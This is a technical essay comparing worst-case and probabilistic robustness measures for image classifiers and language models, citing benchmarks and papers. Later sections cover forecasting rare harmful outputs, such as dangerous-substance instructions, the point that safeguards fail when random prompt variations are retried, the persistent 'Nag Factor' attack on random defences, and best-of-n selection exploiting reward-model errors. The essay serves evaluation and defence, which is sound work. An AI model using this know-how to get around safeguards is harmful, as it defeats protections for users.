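The products leave out images that a network classifies correctly only when they are noisy. Including them could add as many as 16 points for the adversarially trained network and 5 for the standard one, enough to reverse the order at radius 0.03. But noise that changes only 0.37% of the adversarially trained network's correct predictions is unlikely to correct many of its errors. Robey and colleagues, who tested at almost the same radius, also found the standard network about seven points ahead. At radius 0.12, the standard network couldn't catch up even if noise corrected all its errors.

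Zhang and colleagues defend their denominator on the principle that a misclassified image should count as having zero robustness. The principle is good, but applying it would mean keeping the image in the average with a score of zero. They seem to do this elsewhere in the benchmark, because they report that the standard network's accuracy under noise is 6.24 points higher on training images than on test images, and adding that gap to 97.64% would give more than 100%.

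The correction also affects probabilistic accuracy. At a tolerance of τ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues' standard network fell behind their adversarially trained one. This doesn't happen with the *PRBench* networks. After multiplication by clean accuracy, the standard network has 85.2% at that tolerance and the adversarially trained one has 82.2%.

Some variants of adversarial training lose less clean accuracy. The best compromise among the ResNet-18 networks may be one that Zhang and colleagues devised mainly for diagnosis. Its attack looks for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities the most, regardless of the true label. This network has 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. It still classifies about 83% of all test images correctly under uniform noise of radius 0.12, more than any network in the table above.

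### How far noise training moves the boundary

The 0.0% for noise training seems to contradict Ford and colleagues, who found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. In their experiments, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise a network could withstand, though adversarial training had the larger effect on distance and noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance. In line with *PRBench*, Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations in training barely reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images on which their attack succeeded.

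These results are compatible because Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary, ρ(x), while the others counted the images on which an attack succeeds. If AutoAttack used the usual L∞ radius of 8/255, and the boundary near an image is flat and faces in a random direction, an attack within this radius succeeds whenever the boundary is less than about 1.4 away in L2 distance. Noise training could then triple ρ(x) from 0.2 to 0.6, and the attack would still succeed.

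Moving the boundary out to a distance of 1.4 by reducing errors under noise would be very hard. According to the flat-boundary formula, a network with its boundary at that distance misclassifies only 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.6. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had just 62.2% accuracy when trained and tested with less noise, at σ = 0.25. Adversarially trained networks still classify almost half the images correctly under AutoAttack because they train directly on the perturbations that lead to a nearby boundary.

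The amount of noise in training differed too. The *PRBench* network apparently trained on uniform noise of radius 0.03, which has a typical L2 length of about 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for each image, between zero and a maximum such as 0.4, at which the typical length is 22. We should expect the larger noise to shift the boundary more.

The choice of attack may be a third reason. Ford and colleagues searched for errors only with PGD, and networks trained on random perturbations can appear robust under PGD when another attack would still fool them. One network in *PRBench* was trained on the conditional value-at-risk of its loss, so that the worst random perturbations of each image counted the most. It had 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 0.0% under 20 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Ford and colleagues may also have overestimated how much distance noise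 training adds, but they don't report a test that would settle this.

The studies also differ on how much noise training lowers clean accuracy. Sutton and colleagues saw a large drop on CIFAR-10, while the noise-trained *PRBench* networks lost at most 1.5 points. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 1.7 points, from 75.9% to 74.2%, after training with σ up to 0.4. The *PRBench* noise was weak, and an ImageNet photograph has many more pixels than a CIFAR-10 image over which independent noise can cancel out. Drawing σ from a range that starts at zero probably also helps, since the network still trains on some nearly clean images.

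Neither method works as well on new images as on training images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 25 points higher on training images than on test images. Robustness measured on training data therefore probably overstates robustness on new images.

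### Training on less extreme examples

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to improve accuracy under noise by adversarial training on examples that are not the worst ones available. They start from a random image and alternate small random changes with gradient steps that move the image closer to the original and raise the network's loss. After 100 rounds, this produces a random sample from a distribution that favours nearby, misclassified images. They train the network on these samples, giving slightly less weight to those with the highest loss.

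The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a radius of 8/255. The noise figures use 100 random perturbations per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under noise, scale 0.1 | Accuracy under noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, with the one-step signed-gradient attack | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
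| Adversarial, with PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The new method is 3.6 points more accurate than PGD training under the strongest noise and 13 points less accurate under attack. The true gap under attack could be different, because Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir didn't use AutoAttack and both attack figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

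The one-step network shows how widely the two measures can differ. It was trained on adversarial perturbations, and its accuracy under the strongest noise is more than three times that of the standard network, but PGD makes it misclassify almost every image.

These noise figures must again exclude images that the network misclassifies when clean, since several of them exceed the network's clean accuracy by 12 points or more. Multiplying them by clean accuracy reduces the new method's advantage on CIFAR-10. At noise scale 0.2, the new method still classifies 66.5% of all test images correctly, compared with 65.6% for clean logit pairing, which penalises the network when its predictions for the clean and attacked copies of an image differ. At scale 0.1, clean logit pairing leads by 79.4% to 78.8%. The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For ResNet-18 at scale 0.2, the new method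 classifies 32.0% of all test images correctly, compared with 25.6% for PGD training.

The method uses a lower bound on the chance of a correct prediction under noise. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the mean loss over noisy copies is 0.07, at most about 10% of the copies are misclassified, since more errors would raise the mean above 0.07. In general, the probability of error under noise, p(x), is at most the mean loss divided by ln 2. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derive a bound of this kind and train the network to improve it.

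The most direct way to lower the mean loss over noisy copies is to train on noisy copies. Their convergence theorem confirms this, because the exact version of their training step has the same expected gradient as ordinary noise augmentation. The exact version gives high-loss samples much less weight, which undoes the sampler's preference for them. This made training collapse onto the easiest images, so they reduced the strength of the weighting to 0.001. At that strength, two samples whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1%, so the method is very close to plain adversarial training on milder examples.

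They report that, for a larger network on CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowers accuracy under the strongest noise from 67.12% to 63.98%. Differences of 1% in the weights seem too small to cause that drop. Chance variation between training runs is a more likely cause, but the tables don't report it. The samples themselves probably account for most of the method's behaviour.

### When robust training makes other disturbances worse

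Improving both measures doesn't make a network better at handling every change to an image. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. The first three columns of numbers are averages over five levels of severity.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Most severe loss of contrast | Most severe fog |
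|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| On Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 19.4% | 38.0% |

Both kinds of robust training raise the overall average by about five points but severely reduce accuracy on low-contrast images. Adversarial training cuts accuracy on these images by 30 points and noise training by 66, to a level not far above guessing. Training with the larger noise, σ up to 0.4, lowers accuracy on them to 18.0% and the overall average to 74.7%, which is below the average for ordinary training.

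Ford and colleagues don't explain the effect, but a plausible reason is that lowering the contrast shrinks every difference between an image's pixels by the same factor. A network that has learned to ignore small differences may then ignore the ones that show what the picture contains. Fog also reduces contrast, so the same explanation would apply to it.

Measuring accuracy under attack or under Gaussian noise would not reveal the adversarially trained network's weakness to loss of contrast. Even at the mildest loss of contrast, its accuracy is 86.7%, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network, although most of that gap probably reflects the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy.

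### Noise as a check on defences

Accuracy under noise can serve as a test of a claimed defence that takes little compute, because it needs no search for adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues tried this on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. Most of these defences alter the picture before the network classifies it. They reduce the number of brightness levels, compress the picture as a JPEG, smooth or denoise it, move some of its pixels, or resize and pad it at random. The defences had appeared to work because they mask gradients.

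None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence had moved the boundary away from the images, fewer noisy copies should have crossed it. Ford and colleagues argue that the defences' inventors could have used this test to notice the problem, and they recommend scepticism about any defence said to resist small perturbations if it does not also improve performance under other disturbances.

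The test would give a false alarm for the adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small perturbations but tolerates less noise than an ordinary one. Such cases seem rare.

The greater danger is that a network passes a robustness test it should fail. The *PRBench* network trained on conditional value-at-risk would look robust to someone who tested it only with PGD and random noise. This training raises accuracy under noise of radius 0.12 from 47.07% to 68.27%, and 20 steps of PGD find no adversarial example for a third of the test images, but the Carlini–Wagner attack finds one for every image in that third.

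## Measuring language models prompt by prompt

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Unlike in the image-based setup, the same prompt can therefore get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. The input differs too, because a sentence can't be shifted by 0.01 in some direction as an image can.

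### A set of wordings in place of a ball

A distance between texts is easy to define, for example as the number of characters that differ, but texts that are close by this measure can have different meanings. Adding "not" to a question changes only a few characters and can reverse the correct answer. It is also possible to reword a question, changing most of its characters, without changing the answer.

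To test language models, researchers replace the perturbation ball with a set of permitted edits, such as typos, extra spaces, format changes and paraphrases. They still assume that the true label stays the same, and must check this for each kind of edit. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept an edit if the correct answer is unchanged and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. They used a language model to judge 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of edit, and it found five violations. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can change the logic of a question.

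Some sets of edits are small enough to check completely. A prompt of 200 letters has 5,000 variants with one letter replaced by another. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, running all 5,000 would prove whether any of these edits changes its answer. Allowing two replacements raises the number of variants to about 12 million.

### One prompt, ten paraphrases

Suppose a model answers ten paraphrases of a question once each and gets eight right.

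- The mean-prompt accuracy for this question is 80%. Averaged over all questions, it takes the place of accuracy under noise.
- The worst-prompt accuracy is 0%, because at least one paraphrase fails. Averaged over all questions, it is the share that the model answers correctly in every wording, and it takes the place of robust accuracy.

Ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate of the mean. If they are a random sample of the possible wordings, the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%.

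Adding paraphrases to a test can lower the worst result but never raise it. If a model answers each paraphrase of a question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of ten paraphrases right about 60% of the time and all of 100 right less than 1% of the time. Two worst-prompt scores are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number and kind of paraphrases. Like an attack on an image network, a search through paraphrases may miss the worst one, so it can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it.

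According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao and colleagues argue that worst-prompt performance is a lower bound on a model's capability and more informative than the average. A model that responds correctly to eight of ten paraphrases of a question may well be able to answer it, but a user who chooses one of the other two wordings won't get the right answer.

With random sampling, each paraphrase has its own probability of a correct answer. Suppose this is 95% for eight of the paraphrases, 60% for the ninth and 5% for the tenth. The mean is 82.5%, and one run of each paraphrase will probably produce eight or nine correct answers. With enough runs, even the best paraphrase will eventually fail, so it makes more sense to define the worst result as the lowest probability of a correct answer, here 5%.

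The temperature controls how random the draws are. Researchers can remove most of the randomness by setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. If the answer is a single token, the model in this example then gets nine paraphrases right, and the test no longer shows that the ninth is unreliable.

### What typos and quotation marks do to test scores

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The edits fall into four groups:

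- **Word-level edits:** typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Additions:** a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** three kinds of rewording by another language model, GPT-4o.

They tested two commercial models from 2025 and six models with published weights. The table shows results for six of the eight when the prompt contained no solved examples. Each drop is the average number of percentage points a model loses across the six tests under the most harmful edit in the group.

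| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Word-level edits | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
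| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | No drop |

Word-level edits lower every model's score by at least six points, and larger models don't have a clear advantage. Differences between the commercial models are uncertain because the drops vary a lot from test to test. The 95% interval for GPT-5's drop under word-level edits runs from about 4 to 17 points, and Claude's drop falls within it.

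Some of the drops probably have little to do with understanding the question. When the prompt includes solved examples, quotation marks reduce the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.13% to 10.67%, well below chance on questions with four or five options. The scoring counts only answers inside a special tag, which the model may often have failed to use. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 37.20% to 0.92%, because the model copies the broken words into its code, which then no longer runs.

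Edits can also change which model looks better. Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-4B by 78.50% to 75.71% on the original prompts but loses by 62.03% to 68.54% when the prompts are in quotation marks. Across the six models with published weights, a single kind of edit changes the ranking on a test in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Such swaps could also happen by chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

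Combining two edits usually does more damage than either alone, with drops of up to about 45% for Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering helps only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduces the average drop under three word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Each of these drops comes from applying one kind of edit to every question, so none of them measures worst-prompt accuracy. Suppose ten questions are each edited in ten ways. A model answers eight of the ten versions of each question correctly, and each kind of edit causes errors on two questions. The model then scores 80% under every kind of edit, but its worst-prompt accuracy is 0% because it gets no question right in all ten versions. Worst-prompt accuracy on these tests is therefore no higher than the score under the most harmful edit, and may be much lower.

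### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A model can score 80% because it always fails on the same fifth of the questions, or because it fails on a fifth of the wordings of every question. To separate these cases, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts. Let a be the share of wordings of one question that the model answers correctly. Since each answer is simply right or wrong, the total variance is

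Var[a] + E[a(1 − a)]

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the results vary between wordings of the same question. The second part is an average over questions, to which the question with eight correct paraphrases out of ten contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

The score is zero for a model whose failures are always on the same questions. It is 100% for a model that fails on the same share of wordings of every question, even if that share is only 1%, so a high score doesn't mean that a model fails often.

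Brittleness accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the models with published weights, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounts for over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these two tests and now differ mainly in their tolerance of edits.

Guessing is another possible explanation. A model that picks one of four options at random has a = 0.25 on every question, and so a brittleness of 100%. On hard questions such as GPQA's, a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently when the wording changes. With only one run per prompt, any randomness in the output also counts as brittleness, so the scores are upper bounds on the effect of the wording.

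### Random edits that push in one direction

Independent noise in an image mostly cancels out when the decision boundary is flat. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that the effects of random edits to a prompt often don't cancel. They call the average change in a model's internal values or output scores the perturbation-induced bias. If M(x) is one such value and δ is a random perturbation, the bias at x is

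E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

A perturbation that averages zero causes no bias in a linear function, but it can in a non-linear one. For example, adding 1 or −1 with equal probability to a ReLU's input of 0 makes the output 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The unperturbed output is 0, so the bias is 0.5.

A bias can push many prompts towards the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 on the original prompt, and random edits reduce the lead by 1.5 on average. The typical edited prompt then has a lead of 0.5, so a little further variation can change the answer. The bias can also increase the lead, and on some tasks the edits improved accuracy.

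The proposed remedy estimates the bias and subtracts it from the model's scores. The more flexible version predicts the bias with a linear formula fitted on original and edited prompts. It requires access to the model's internals but no correct labels, and it adds almost no running time.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using 200 examples per task and 200 random edits per example. Format edits change the layout of the prompt, and text edits add typos, markup, lookalike characters or invisible characters. The first three columns of figures are relative changes in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies. The last two are the share of examples with a certificate.

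| Edits and model | Accuracy lost to edits | Share of the loss recovered | Change on original prompts | Certified before correction | Certified after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Format, Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Format, Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Text, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
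| Text, Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Text, Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction recovers much of the loss in most rows, but it lowers accuracy on the original prompts, in one case by a sixth. The losses in the first column overstate how fragile the models are in general, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which edits lowered accuracy by more than 1%.

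### Certificates for a share of the edits

The certificates guarantee a correct answer on at least 90% of random edits. In simplified form, an example is certified if the correct answer's lead is larger than the average reduction in that lead caused by the edits, plus a safety margin. One version uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and requires a margin of √10 (about 3.16) standard deviations for a failure rate of 10%.

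Suppose the lead is 2, and the edits reduce it by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4. The required lead is 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.4 = 1.76, so the example gets a certificate. If the edits instead reduce the lead by 1 on average, the required lead rises to 2.26 and the example gets no certificate, unless the correction removes enough of the bias.

This test is cautious, because 1.28 standard deviations would be enough if the losses followed a normal distribution. In the experiments, the models correctly answered nearly 100% of the edited versions of certified examples, well above the guaranteed 90%.

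These certificates put an upper bound on the failure probability p(x), so the share of certified examples is a lower bound on probabilistic accuracy at τ = 0.1. Unlike with a certified radius, an example can be certified even if one permitted edit always makes the model fail.

Randomized smoothing, which gives worst-case guarantees, also has versions for language models. Some randomly hide parts of the prompt instead of adding Gaussian noise. According to Zhou and colleagues, these methods need several runs per prompt and apply mostly to classification. They also depend on the model's average performance on perturbed prompts, so they can't help much if that performance is poor.

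### Which results about images still apply

The logical relations between the measures carry over to text because they don't depend on geometry. If the model fails on one paraphrase of a prompt, it is not robust to the whole set of paraphrases. If it succeeds on all 200 random edits of a prompt, its failure probability is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, the same bound as for 200 noisy copies of an image.

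The flat-boundary formula and the √d law don't apply to edits of this kind. Both assume small movements in a continuous space, with random noise that is equally strong in every direction. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so distances can be measured inside it, but a typo can replace one token with several unrelated ones. Most points in that internal space correspond to no text, so a certified radius there is little help in determining which rewordings are safe.

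Sutton and colleagues' theorem that random noise almost never causes errors in high dimensions seems to conflict with these experiments, in which random edits often caused errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how few dimensions matter. For each task, the models' internal representations varied mainly along four or five directions. In five dimensions, the theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 45% when the noise reaches five times as far as the nearest error. The theorem may therefore be correct without implying that random edits to prompts rarely cause errors. It is unclear whether larger models, or tasks with longer answers, also have so few relevant dimensions.

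### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Some outputs are harmful enough to matter even if they occur once in a billion prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simple version of the problem of estimating how often such outputs occur. They draw random prompts from a known distribution and estimate how often the model outputs a particular token. The model always picks the highest-scoring token, so only the prompt is random.

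The experiments used small models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Running about 4.3 billion prompts for each combination of model and prompt type gave the true probabilities. The tokens selected for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

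One family of methods uses importance sampling, favouring prompt tokens that raise the target token's score. The other extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each prompt's activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 prompts into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and QLD counts how many produce the target token. The method relies on the two parts being independent, which is only approximately true.

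Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation and both beat plain sampling. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero, where their error measure is undefined. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while estimates from QLD, an activation extrapolation method, were too high.

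Parulekar and Liu propose a version of multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues had applied to images. The method needs small random steps, which text doesn't allow, so they take the steps in the space of the 512 activations just before the model computes its token scores. Their estimates are closer to the true values on average than QLD's, but the errors vary more from token to token. The method also samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and its poor fit for extreme values caused some large underestimates. A failure found in activation space may not correspond to any real prompt.

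Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. The measure that Wu and Hilton used penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4. QLD does better on this measure because it errs on the high side. When both errors are penalized about equally, the splitting method does better for the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods roughly tie for the two-layer model. Underestimating the probability of a harmful output is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

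### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the model will behave at that larger scale. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses the query every time in a short test.

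The risk is often concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

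The table shows an invented example with a test of 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here two-thirds.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
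| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

From this line, they forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. The second quantity corresponds to one minus probabilistic accuracy.

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with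 about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these results use the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

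They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. Safeguards that hold on a single try can therefore fail when someone tries many random variations of a prompt.

The forecasts share a weakness with CLEVER, which also uses extreme-value theory to extrapolate from a sample. If the sample contains nothing from the dangerous region, the fitted line can't account for that region. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, it also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model's answers, and the experiments did not test how accurate the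 forecasts are under those conditions.

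## What each measure supports in a judgement about safety

What any robustness figure means depends on how the inputs arise. Sensor noise occurs by chance. An attacker or an optimisation program searches for an input that causes an error. Fog or a new camera changes the conditions for every image at once.

### Chance, and the number of exposures

For sensor noise, the relevant quantity is the failure probability p(x) under the noise the sensor actually produces. Whether a given p(x) is acceptable depends on how often the system will face such inputs. If exposures fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ. The table uses p(x) = 0.0001, which means the network classifies 99.99% of noisy copies correctly.

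| Exposures | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 exposures below 1%, p(x) has to be below about one in a million. Showing that by plain sampling takes about three million noisy copies without a failure.

Someone who rejects a network because the distance ρ(x) is small might be rejecting it for a failure that the sensor's noise almost never causes.

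Engineers also need to convert p(x) into the units of their system. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, from systems that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers rate continuous systems by failures per unit of time and on-demand systems by the probability of failure per demand. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so p(x) = 0.0001 means about 11 misclassified frames an hour. That may be harmless if the vehicle reacts only to three wrong frames in a row. If failures are independent, such a run would start about once in nine million hours.

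### When failures come together

That figure holds only if frames fail independently. Suppose that one camera in 10,000 has a scratched lens that makes the network fail on every frame, and that the other cameras never cause a failure. A random frame from a random camera still fails with probability 0.0001. But someone who takes 10,000 frames with one camera has a 0.01% chance of seeing any failure, rather than the 63% chance they would have if failures were independent. With the scratched camera, all 10,000 frames fail, so waiting for three wrong frames in a row gives no protection.

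Correlation between failures can make it less likely that any failure occurs but far more likely that failures repeat. If we don't know how failures depend on each other, a failure probability of 0.0001 per exposure means that the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 exposures could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

A standard noise test can't reveal this problem because it draws fresh noise for every copy, which makes the trials independent. Zhao argues that a reliability model has to include the dependencies between failures and the architecture of the whole system. He regards safety as a property of that system, including its backups, fail-safes and human supervisors. He lists end-to-end case studies connecting p(x) to a system-level claim as future work.

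### Search by an attacker or an optimiser

An attacker who can search for perturbations that cause errors needs only ρ(x) to be within the size of perturbation they can make. When there is an attacker, the failure probability p(x) measures only the effort of the least capable one, who tries perturbations at random and needs about 1/p(x) attempts on average.

Repeated attempts also weaken defences that rely on randomness. If a defence behaves differently each time, an attacker can submit the same input until it gets through, which *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls the "Nag Factor". If a random defence stops an adversarial image 95% of the time, the image has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries and a 99.4% chance in 100 tries. In the paper's experiments, robustness did not fall when deterministic versions replaced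 random defences, which suggests that the randomness had not been providing it.

Robust accuracy can also overstate safety if the attacker chooses the starting image. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so an attacker given one random image fails about three times in four. An attacker who can choose from ten random images finds at least one vulnerable image about 95% of the time.

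A search can select a network's errors even when nobody intends harm. Developers often use a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, to choose among another model's answers. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to one in every 10,000 answers and makes no other mistakes. It is 99.99% accurate on random answers. But a program that generates 10,000 answers independently and keeps the highest-scoring one ends up with a bad answer 63% of the time, by the same calculation as for sensor noise.

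*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) connects adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimisation. The distance ρ(x) covers only part of this risk, because an optimiser doesn't have to stay near any particular input. A better test is to run an optimiser of realistic strength against the model and have people check what it selects.

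Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can sample from that distribution, train on it and measure accuracy under it, just as with noise. That measurement is no longer useful when the attacker can study the retrained model and search again.

### A shift in conditions

Fog affects every image for hours, so the best evidence is accuracy on images taken in fog. Neither ρ(x) nor accuracy under Gaussian noise is a good substitute, because fog is not chosen to cause an error and does not vary randomly from frame to frame. Adversarial training improved both measures for one CIFAR-10 network but lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points on images with very low contrast.

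How common each condition is also matters. Suppose a vehicle's network misclassifies 0.01% of images in clear weather and 2% in fog.

| Share of images taken in fog | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that occur in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | – |
| 5% | 0.11% | 91% |
| 30% | 0.61% | 99% |

The network is the same in every row, but moving it to a foggier region raises the failure rate more than fivefold. Zhao therefore wants the test distribution to follow the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. A new camera can invalidate the old profile, and more testing with the old camera cannot correct for that.

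### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable threshold, not eliminate every adversarial example. Zhao, who also worked on that benchmark, thinks worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign environments. *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) similarly argues that exact verification may be unduly pessimistic because it considers only the worst case.

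Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training treats all perturbations in the ball alike, so a network may give up accuracy to deal with a few rare events in regions of tiny volume. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) says the usual worst-case adversary may be "too strong and unnatural", especially in high dimensions. It replaces that adversary with a lazy one, who chooses a set of perturbations and a distribution over them, then draws one at random.

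Critics reply that a real adversary doesn't choose inputs at random. Sutton and colleagues argue that a classifier that tolerates noise but has adversarial examples nearby is dangerous because its test results look excellent. An attacker with access to gradients can find the weakness efficiently, which random testing can't do.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ about what will select the perturbations, which varies by application. A lazy adversary is a reasonable model of sensor noise but a poor model of a fraudster. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same distinction between purposes, contrasting a defence for a spam filter, whose attackers may have no direct access to the model, with a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system. It also notes that real attackers may have little financial reason to make such cars crash.

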